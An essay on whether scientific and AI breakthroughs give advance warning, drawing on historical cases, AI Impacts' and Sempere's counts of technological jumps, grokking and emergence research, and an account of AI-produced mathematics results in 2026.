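Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are the curves of certain cubic equations. His proof was a public sign, since it connected an isolated puzzle to a central problem in number theory. Most specialists still had little hope of a proof of the theorem, because they thought the conjecture was out of reach too. Andrew Wiles was more hopeful, and he put aside his other projects to work on the conjecture at home in Princeton for seven years. He published older results from time to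 time so that colleagues wouldn't wonder what he was doing.

In January 1993, Andrew Wiles told his colleague Nick Katz about his work on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. To check part of the argument, they presented it as a graduate course with a dull title. The students didn't know what the calculations were for and stopped coming, until only Katz was left. For a few weeks, a large part of the proof was on a blackboard in a room that any student in the department could enter. Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge on 23 June. Katz then helped to uncover a serious gap, which Wiles struggled with for about a year. On 19 September 1994, Wiles, like Szilard, was close to giving up when he saw the solution.

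Yitang Zhang's result had a clearer precursor. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2. Before Zhang, nobody had proved this for any fixed difference, however large. In 2005, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım came close by showing that some gaps between neighbouring primes are as small as you like compared with the average gap. Their method would have given a fixed difference if a slightly stronger result about how primes are distributed had been available. Leading specialists tried to supply the missing result and failed.

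In April 2013, Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, submitted a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The journal accepted it within about five weeks. In November 2013, James Maynard reached a bound of 600 by a different and simpler method, and by 2014 a group collaboration had reduced it to 246. The second method suggests that the problem was less difficult in 2012 than specialists supposed. They had known for years that a solution might be close, but they could see no sign in 2012 that it was any closer than in 2008.

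David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, supposedly misjudged how soon three problems would be solved. In a lecture around 1920, the story goes, he said that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of primes, and that the youngest people in the room might see Fermat's Last Theorem proved. But he said nobody present would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it isn't a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. That proof came first, in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive. Fermat's Last Theorem was proved in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved.

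The story is plausible, but the evidence for it is only moderately good. Constance Reid's 1970 biography of Hilbert tells it on the authority of the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel, who had been in the audience about half a century earlier. Hilbert's published lecture of 1900 calls the third problem very difficult but doesn't rank the three. In another anecdote, which is no better supported, Hilbert says that if he woke after a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. That hardly suggests he expected an early proof. Even if Siegel's version is entirely accurate, it gives one expert's ranking of three problems, which have only six possible orders.

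### Comparing the cases

The table gives the most specific sign in each case and how long before the event it was available.

| Event | Specific sign | Who could see it | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, 1938 | Puzzling products of uranium, and Noddack's suggestion | Nuclear physicists and chemists, but almost nobody read it correctly | 4 years |
| Chain reaction, 1942 | Published evidence that fission releases neutrons | Any physicist | 3 years 8 months |
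| Powered flight, 1903 | The 1902 glider | The Wrights and a few contacts | 14 months |
| Wiles's announcement, 1993 | His disguised course | Katz, and students who didn't recognise it | A few months |
| Zhang's result, 2013 | The near miss of 2005 | Number theorists | 8 years |

In every case, somebody could have found a sign beforehand. But in the two cases with the longest notice, the sign gave no indication of the year the event would come, and in the case with the shortest, only one person could have recognised it. A specialist outside the team, forecasting a year ahead, would have had a fair chance of expecting the event in perhaps two of the five cases, the chain reaction and powered flight. With the same detection probability, two in five, the forecaster in the first worked example lowered her forecast from 5% to 3.2%.

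Five cases are too few to support a number like that, and these five aren't a fair sample. People remember Rutherford's and Wilbur Wright's predictions because they were wrong. Suppose 30 of every 100 breakthroughs surprise the experts, and those 30 are each nine times as likely as the others to become famous stories. About 79% of the famous stories would then be surprises. So the detection probability is probably higher than the anecdotes suggest.

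This evidence also omits how often a field looks quiet when no breakthrough is coming, which the likelihood ratio depends on too. Correct forecasts that nothing was about to happen must far outnumber the famous mistakes, but they are rarely retold. A physicist who said in 1910 that atomic power wouldn't arrive the next year would have been right, and nobody tells that story.

### Reading old signs with the answer in hand

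Knowing how events turned out also changes how their early signs look, an effect known as hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and telling some of them how it had ended. Those who were told an outcome judged it to have been more likely than the others did, even when the outcome was invented.

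Szilard's 1934 patent application, filed more than four years before the discovery of fission, names uranium and thorium as elements that might release energy when they break up. The passage looks remarkable now because uranium later powered the first chain reaction, but a reader in 1934 had no reason to single uranium out. The application was mainly about beryllium, which couldn't work, and it mentioned uranium because physicists already knew that it was radioactive.

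In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, scientists produce artificial radioactivity in 1933 and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956. Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie announced artificial radioactivity in January 1934. Szilard had read the novel in 1932 and thought of it only as fiction. That was right at the time, because so many novelists had imagined inventions that one of them was likely to guess a date well.

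A fair test of an old warning sign is how often similar signs appeared without a breakthrough following. Noddack's suggestion was still worth testing, because the experiment would have required few resources. But someone who treated every unorthodox suggestion in the physics and chemistry journals of 1934 as a sign of a coming breakthrough would have had constant false alarms. Beryllium was a false alarm, and so was Langley's large machine, which had more money and prestige behind it than the Wrights' had.

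Hindsight can also make sceptics look more foolish than they were. Rutherford's objection to proton beams was correct, but his forecast failed because he extended the objection to methods that nobody had yet thought of.

### Counting jumps instead of choosing stories

A count that sets its rules beforehand avoids some of these problems. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for past cases in which a measure of technology leapt far ahead of its trend. The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions. For each one, they chose measures with historical data, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day. They then estimated how fast the measure had been improving and expressed each new record as a number of years of progress at that rate:

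size of jump = (progress since the last data point ÷ past progress per year) − years since the last data point

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now stands at 800, it has gained in five years what would have taken 100 at the old rate, so the jump is worth 95 years of progress at that rate. For trends that had been growing by a steady percentage, the researchers made the same comparison using an exponential path. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

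*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends, though her summary and the full page have 38. Ten events caused large, robust jumps and five caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 caused jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, but in trends too noisy or short for the jumps to mean much. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump, but on average such jumps occurred only about once per thousand years in each trend.

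The ten events are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor.

AI Impacts acknowledges that it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a third is something like an upper limit for similar trends in general. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in 2020 with *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, read about each one, and judged whether its history contained a jump. He thought that 19 did, 13 might and 18 probably didn't. He classed the jumps in 12 of the technologies (24%) as big.

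The lower figure is what you would expect from a fairer sample, but Sempere relied on his own judgement after a short look at each technology. He also suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) justifies calling the jump in aviation "big" by noting that the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them. That may be true of the inventors, but it doesn't measure how much flying improved.

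Sempere guessed that a thorough investigation would confirm a third of his big jumps as large and robust, which would leave four in 50, or 8%. Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts study replied under the post that the study had examined eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, seven of which he had listed as plausibly having big jumps. It found a jump in three of the eight, and all three were large and robust. By that standard, his one-third guess was about right, although eight cases are very few.

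Annual rates are more useful to a forecaster than the percentages. Among technologies that had a big jump after 1750, Sempere found an average wait of 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start if that was later. This gives a rate of about 1% a year, but only for technologies that do jump at some point. He put the chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump at about 10%, so the rate for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year. A cruder calculation divides the 11 big jumps by 13,500 technology-years (50 technologies over the 270 years from 1750 to 2020) and gives a similar rate of 0.08% a year. This is slightly too low because many of the technologies began after 1750.

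The 0.1% figure does not carry over directly to AI, which attracts much more money and talent than fields such as candle making. Sempere raised the figure for AI to about 0.6% a year and added that such rates might apply only while people are doing the research. The counts are still a useful check on a starting probability. A forecaster who starts at 5% for one particular idea is assuming that it is much more likely to cause a jump than an ordinary technology is in a typical year, and should be able to explain why.

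### The choice of measure

Whether a technology appears to have jumped depends heavily on what is measured. Nuclear weapons are a clear example. For about a thousand years, the best explosives had between roughly half and twice the power of TNT for their weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the first bombs were so expensive that AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

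Sempere counts the Wright brothers' flight as a big jump, but AI Impacts' airspeed records start with the Wrights, so they contain no earlier trend to compare it with. The speed of crossing the Atlantic did jump, in 1919. The Wrights' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, only six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, its crossing would not have been a substantial jump in speed. Aeroplanes instead got faster for 16 years before they had the range to cross, so all of that progress appeared in the record at once.

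How far ahead of its time a breakthrough appears also depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing by a steady percentage. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and if that acceleration is the real trend, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

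Large jumps were also concentrated in measures of a product's features, such as a ship's size or a building's height. The 16 measures of this kind averaged two large jumps each, while the six that tracked how well a product did its main job had none. This is roughly what we would expect from Christiano's argument about heavily funded fields. A feature that few people care about can go unimproved until somebody decides to spend money on it. The Paris Gun, for example, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. It did so mainly because Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and accepted a small shell and poor accuracy to do it.

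A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* thought the distinction between smooth and sudden progress was nearly useless, because a historian with enough archives and hindsight can find some measure that rose smoothly before almost any event. If only a few specialists saw that measure rise at the time, and they didn't understand what it meant, it didn't help anyone else much. The commenter asked whether the growth of large ships had seemed gradual to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he hadn't gone looking for smooth curves, and that he counted radar as a jump even though engineers had built a series of gradually better versions. His reply defends his count, but the commenter's point still applies to forecasting, since a smooth curve is a warning only to people who are watching it and know why it matters.

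### Jumps that people could see coming

Not every jump is a surprise, however. The second transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1866, counts as a jump of 1,335 years of progress, but anyone who read a newspaper already knew that people were trying to lay one. The first cable had worked for about a month in 1858, and crowds had celebrated it in the streets. Another attempt had failed publicly in 1865. Message speed still jumped suddenly because a cable can't carry messages across the ocean until it reaches the other side.

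By a rough classification, six of the ten large jumps were like this. The pyramid, the ship, the bridge and the two cables were enormous building projects, and the pilots of 1919 were competing for a prize that a newspaper had offered before the war. Three more, the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons and the missile, came from military programmes that hid their work. But Grace points out that an observer could have predicted the missile's 1957 jump from the speed and range of earlier rockets. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record of such crossings managed 288 knots. Once rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, a jump was coming, though its date was uncertain.

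Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. From 1911, researchers slowly found materials that worked at higher temperatures, but a theory published in 1957 seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin, or about −243 degrees Celsius. In 1986, two researchers in Switzerland found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. Hardly anyone had expected this of a ceramic, and a forecaster looking for signs a year earlier would have found none, along with a respected theory that explained their absence. AI Impacts measured the discovery as a jump of only 26 years of progress at the earlier rate. Early in 1987, other researchers changed the ceramic's composition and passed 90 kelvin, a jump of 140 years. Only the 1987 jump is on AI Impacts' list of ten, and by then laboratories around the world were racing to achieve it.

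The new idea came with almost no warning but moved the record only a little, and the large jump came after several months of warning. Fission followed the same pattern over a longer period. Hahn and Strassmann's surprising discovery in December 1938 did not change any measure of explosive power. The 7,000-year jump came in 1945, more than six years later.

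## Whether past AI advances gave notice

There was no specific sign of ceramic superconductors a year before they appeared. By contrast, each of the best-known new AI methods since 2010 had a public precursor at least a year earlier. Few people outside the specialty had read about these precursors, and many of those who had expected little to come of them.

### Four new methods

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their neural network, now called AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, while the next-best entry had 26.2%. The winners in 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%, and extending that trend gives about 23.4% for 2012. By AI Impacts' formula, the jump equalled (25.8 − 15.3) ÷ 2.4 − 1, or about 3.4 years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet redirected the field even though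 this is well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires to call a jump a discontinuity. However, two contests make a very short trend.

There had been specific warnings before AlexNet. In August 2011, a Swiss group used the same kind of network to win a contest in recognising German traffic signs, making about half as many errors as people did. The same month, Microsoft researchers reported that neural networks had cut errors in transcribing telephone conversations by about a third. Many vision researchers still had doubts. Early in 2012, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks, withdrew a paper from a leading vision conference in protest at the reviews, although his group's network had set record scores. Opinion changed within about a year of AlexNet, and most of the leading entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest used similar networks.

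In May 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in WIRED that a machine might beat the best players in about ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional, Fan Hui, 17 months later, and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. The clearest sign came after Coulom's guess, in December 2014, when two groups, one of which included DeepMind researchers, published neural networks that chose good Go moves without searching ahead. Someone who read those papers had good reason to expect a strong program well before 2024. Yet even after DeepMind had published AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, Lee predicted that he would lose at most one of his five games against the program, and he lost four.

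Among past advances, the transformer best fits Yudkowsky's view that people don't recognise the signs at the time. In June 2016, a year before the transformer paper, Google researchers published a small model built on attention, a technique for weighing how relevant each word is to every other word. It matched the best systems on one test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with about a tenth as many adjustable numbers. Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote both papers. There is no well-known forecast from 2016 that such a design would dominate the field.

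Even "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, presented it mainly as a better way to translate. Specialists saw how widely it applied after October 2018, when Google's BERT, a language model based on it, set records on a range of tests. Most of the public first knowingly used a transformer in ChatGPT, more than five years after the paper. Yudkowsky, like nearly everyone else, had missed the most important sign when he published his essay about unreadable signs four months after the transformer paper. The recent advances he names in it are AlphaGo and a method of generating images.

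Reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, came with the most advance notice. By a year earlier, researchers had shown that language models do better when they write out their steps, and that a model can improve by training on its own successful reasoning. OpenAI had also published a way to grade each step of a solution. In July 2023, Noam Brown, who had built AI systems for poker, announced that he was joining OpenAI to generalize the methods he had used. That November, Reuters reported on an internal project called Q*. Its sources mentioned a possible threat to humanity but described a model that could do some grade-school mathematics, so readers couldn't easily tell whether the report was important.

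In February 2022, Christiano put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Reasoning models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That result favours Yudkowsky's forecast, which gave it at least twice the probability, but both men thought it unlikely.

| Advance | Public a year earlier | Forecast | Time to wide recognition |
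|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks, 2012 | Traffic-sign and speech results | 23.4% error by trend, against 15.3% in fact | About a year |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Networks that chose good Go moves | Ten years, made in 2014 | Immediate |
| Transformer, 2017 | A small model built on attention | None well known | 16 months for specialists, five years for the public |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Methods for training on written-out steps | Under 8% and over 16% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | Days for specialists, four months for investors |

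Judging by these cases, a specialist had a better chance of seeing a specific sign in AI than in physics or aviation. But these precursors also look more informative in hindsight than they were, because few people remember the ideas that looked just as promising and failed. In October 2017, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a new kind of network built from "capsules". It got much more attention from the press than the transformer had, and little came of it.

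An observer who counts every such paper as a warning sign will have constant false alarms. If she had counted only results that most of the field found impressive, she would have seen no sign in 2016 that the transformer was coming.

### Steady change behind a flat score

An observer can also watch the right system closely and see no warning because her measure doesn't change. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon answered all of those correctly, but their accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for thousands of rounds of training before rising quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

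The researchers analyzed a trained network to find out how it did the sums. It had learned to represent each number as a position on a circle, so that adding became rotating, much as adding hours works on a clock face. Only a few rotation speeds mattered. The researchers then took saved copies of the network from earlier in training and removed the parts that used those speeds. This hurt performance more and more in later copies, even while the score on unseen pairs was still flat.

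The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built a general method alongside the memorised answers. The score jumped mainly in a third phase, when training removed the memorised answers. Anyone watching the score would have concluded that nothing was happening in the second phase, when most of the useful change took place.

This shows that the absence of visible signs can mislead even a close observer, but it doesn't provide a ready-made way to get advance warning. Nanda and colleagues knew which parts to look for only because they had studied the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that researchers typically build such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them retroactively. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to work by Barak and colleagues in 2022 on parities, puzzles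 in which a few hidden bits out of many determine the answer. Somebody training a second, similar network might get advance warning from a measure of this kind, but the person who trained the first would not have.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a theory by Varma and colleagues of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later learns a general method. In their account, the two methods compete, and training favours the one that needs smaller weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The researchers predicted and then confirmed two effects. A network that has grokked can go back to memorising if it is trained further on too few examples, and one trained on a borderline number of examples may learn to generalise only partly. People who understand a mechanism that well can forecast a jump, but nobody has a comparable account of how a large language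 model acquires most of its abilities.

In other cases, the jump comes from how people score the answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer has 30 symbols and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the chance that the whole answer is right goes from 0.1% to 4%, 21% and 74%. The model improves steadily, but its score on a test that gives no partial credit stays near zero and then jumps. The three researchers found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities on a large collection of language tests appeared under two such all-or-nothing measures.

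Gradual gains in partial success can help a forecaster who is able to measure them, but the jump is still real for everybody else, because people often need the whole answer. A single wrong step invalidates a proof. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 5% of 300-step proofs, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete about 74%. Real steps aren't independent, and models can check their own work, but the arithmetic suggests how AI could fail at research mathematics for years and then succeed at a good deal of it within months.

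Later work tries to predict such jumps. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this let them predict whether models that used up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. In a 2023 paper, Hu and colleagues had small models attempt each problem many times, which let them detect success rates as low as one in several thousand.

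Both methods need access to the models, and both forecast how capable models will become with a known way of training. They can make a lack of progress on a particular ability much more informative to the people who run the tests, but they can't predict whether somebody is about to think of a new way to train models.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

A much larger test of whether AI advances give notice then came in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 63% full solutions and 27% special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three of the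 manuscripts.

Three more results followed within seven weeks. On 26 October, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic posted a refutation of the same hypothesis that its own model had found separately. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

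Alpöge released that proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled the next day and that a second, independently written checker found no errors.

The general signs had been clear for months. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to about 19% that December. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Planned Obsolescence reports that several systems got perfect scores at the July 2026 Olympiad, a year after every model had failed its hardest problem.

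AI had also begun to solve famous math problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the first to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward.

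Young mathematicians had noticed AI's progress in their field. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before 6 October. Outside mathematics, the panels of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* had also raised their expectations of AI's impact by the spring of 2026.

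### Who had specific signs

Some people had notice of the October release. WIRED reported that OpenAI held a closed meeting with about 40 leading mathematicians in August and hinted that its internal model had solved more than a hundred open problems. 凤凰网's *数学大爆炸！OpenAI 一夜攻克722个数学难题，准黎曼猜想已被证明* (2026), a Chinese news story, repeats this account but also says the release came without warning. Both can be true, because the warning had reached only about 40 people. The public had a weaker hint. OpenAI had already announced a 45% success rate, as Leech and colleagues point out, although the rate on the roughly 4,000 problems in the October release was only about 9%.

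Neither sign indicated which problems would be solved. At a 9% success rate, any particular problem is unlikely to be solved, but the whole group is very likely to include a remarkable result. If 20 famous problems each have a 9.3% chance of being solved, independently of one another, the chance that at least one is solved is about 86%. A mathematician who had thought about one of those problems for years and seen no progress on it would have been right to expect it to remain unsolved, but wrong to conclude that the season would bring no remarkable results.

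The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis seems to have come with no specific warning outside Anthropic and OpenAI. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic's model found the core of the refutation on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later. If the result had depended on rare luck, two laboratories would probably not have found it in the same month. More probably, both had models that had recently become strong enough, or the October release had encouraged both to try harder problems.

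Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So the hypothesis was easier to refute than the field had believed, just as bounded gaps between primes turned out in 2013 to be easier to prove than expected. Outsiders had no more notice of the local smoothing proof, which OpenAI's model found on 18 October and the company published eight days later. Mathematicians had settled a related problem in three dimensions in 2025, which was a sign of progress in the area, but it didn't suggest that a solution in every dimension would come within the next year or so.

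The Riemann hypothesis is different because a weaker version had already appeared in public. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, each point's real part, one of its two coordinates, lies between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that it is always exactly ½. Before October, nobody had proved that it always stays below some fixed number less than 1. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved that it is never greater than ⅞, for Riemann's function and a family of related ones. Mathematicians call this kind of result a quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

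Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought a result like OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann Hypothesis "complete science fiction". But the material for the proof was already public. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* credits techniques that the university's Alexander Dunn and other mathematicians had developed. By 19 October, human experts had worked through the proof, and readers of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) could know about it.

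Christiano's view predicts this order of events, but the weaker version came only 45 days before the stronger one. For Zhang's theorem on primes, the near miss came eight years before. When the gap is a few weeks, a forecaster who checks for precursors once a year will usually see them only after the breakthrough.

The people closest to the proof didn't have much more notice. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline from another argument, which OpenAI announced on 6 October, to the full proof on 16 November. Alpöge recognised the October argument at once as a version of a known method for a simpler analogue of the problem, but he realised only during the later work that the method would settle the hypothesis itself. Only a few people knew about the finished proof for the next four days.

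A few mathematicians had seen another possible sign, a draft proof of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared months earlier. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the draft became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof, and readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's within hours. Mathematicians had seen many faulty proofs of the hypothesis, so even those who knew about the draft had little reason to expect a correct one that autumn.

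### What forecasters expected

The signs moved forecasts in the right direction, but much too slowly. In July 2026, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in the 2040s. By the week before the proof, that estimate had moved only to 2035. Mowshowitz notes that some forecasters don't update their entries often, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

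Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested 2050 as the date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, places that remark about a month before Metaculus's last estimate, so Tao seems to have made it after the quasi-Riemann result. He had explained in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. He may well have been right about that, since Alpöge describes some of the ideas in the proof as new. But he misjudged how soon someone would find the missing idea, as a sceptic about language models could have done in 2021.

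A median of 2035 doesn't rule out 2026. With a constant hazard rate, it implies a chance of about 7% in any one year and 0.8% in any 40 days. Claude did worse in an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford shared, putting the chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within 40 days at 0.05% and calling any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. When Claude reviewed its answer, it identified its main error as failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask about such a narrow period unless something has happened.

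Forecasters did better on broader questions. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, which was substantial for such a short period. A year earlier, the typical expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 5% for the ten months in which OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes.

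Some forecasters expected it sooner. In July 2025, a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55% probability to the years 2025 to 2029. At a seminar in September 2025, somebody asked the mathematician Olle Häggström whether a human or an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis. He bet on AI because human efforts had been stuck for so long, he recalls in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), but he gave no date. Citing only the forecasts of 2035 and 2050 would make the experts seem more uniformly surprised than they were.

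Afterwards, one prediction market on whether P versus NP, the central open problem of computer science, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks that this was an overreaction, but that 5% had been too low. A forecaster who has to raise her estimate tenfold after such an event probably paid too little attention to the general signs before it.

### Discoveries by AI and discoveries about AI

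All of these are breakthroughs that AI made in mathematics and computer science, not new ideas about how to build AI, so they are only indirect evidence about whether such an idea would be preceded by visible warning signs. An open problem in mathematics has an exact statement, so OpenAI could give its model a list of 4,000 such problems, and a computer can check a proof in Lean without an experiment. An undiscovered training method can't be stated in advance, and testing a candidate may take weeks on expensive chips.

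Yudkowsky argues that the difference won't last. He wrote after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should extend to anything developers can test definitively, including making AI better at building AI. Someone else suggested that the hypothesis had been easier to prove than people thought. Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, agreed, but replied that far more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than people think. Williams thinks it equally possible that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code.

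Soares's reply is good because it doesn't depend on how general the models are. If experts overestimated the difficulty of several old problems in one season, their estimates of how hard the missing ideas in AI are also deserve less trust. That is a reason to raise the starting probability of a breakthrough, but the mathematical results remain a general sign because they don't identify any particular idea.

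### A flood of papers

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky imagined a sudden flood of papers in which AI overcame interesting and frightening challenges at an increasing pace. Some sober sceptics would then suggest that AGI might be only 15 years away, and very shortly before the end it might even become acceptable to say ten years. Other people would still protest that AI couldn't do this or that, and heads of laboratories would still write articles against alarm.

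The flood of papers has come, though he seems to have had in mind papers by people about what AI could do, and the papers in October 2026 were by an AI. Its results came at an increasing pace, with one well-known conjecture in May, a Millennium problem in September, and hundreds of results in a day in October.

Yudkowsky greatly underestimated what people would dare to say. Even Ord's median date of 2038 was only 12 years away, and Christiano thought superintelligence might come within a year. Yudkowsky also expected the last sceptics to object that no AI wrote computer science papers. AI systems now write such papers, and people still disagree about AGI.

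Yudkowsky was right only about that disagreement. He called the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, gave this some support in 2024 when he said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it. Yet three days after the announcement, Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agreed that AGI was probably near but argued that people shouldn't become more pessimistic, because AI had become superhuman at research before it could act freely in the world. Within a week, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI was incapable of real creativity because it had never posed a question as good as Riemann's.

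Yudkowsky deserves only limited credit for predicting the flood, since he called it "an implausibly specific scenario that I made up for the sake of concreteness". Nobody can yet check the most important part of the scenario, that the flood comes shortly before AGI. He will have described the order of events fairly well if AGI arrives in 2027, but an arrival in 2045 would make the flood of 2026 a false alarm.

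## Whether outsiders would see the signs

Outsiders usually see a warning sign only if someone inside the project sees it first and word gets out. In August 2026, for example, about 40 mathematicians heard a hint of what OpenAI would release that October, and almost nobody else did. If insiders have a 70% chance of seeing a sign that a breakthrough is imminent, and 30% of such signs reach the public, outsiders have a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing one.

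The table gives rough guesses for different observers. Each observer initially gives X a 5% chance of arriving within a year and has a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Observer | What they can see | Detection probability | Forecast after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team | Its own experiments | 70% | 1.6% |
| The rest of its laboratory | Internal results and talk | 60% | 2.2% |
| Rival laboratories | Gossip, job applicants, their own similar work | 40% | 3.2% |
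| Its government | Whatever the laboratory discloses | 30% | 3.7% |
| Other researchers | Papers and released models | 20% | 4.2% |
| Everyone else | The news | 5% | 5.0% |

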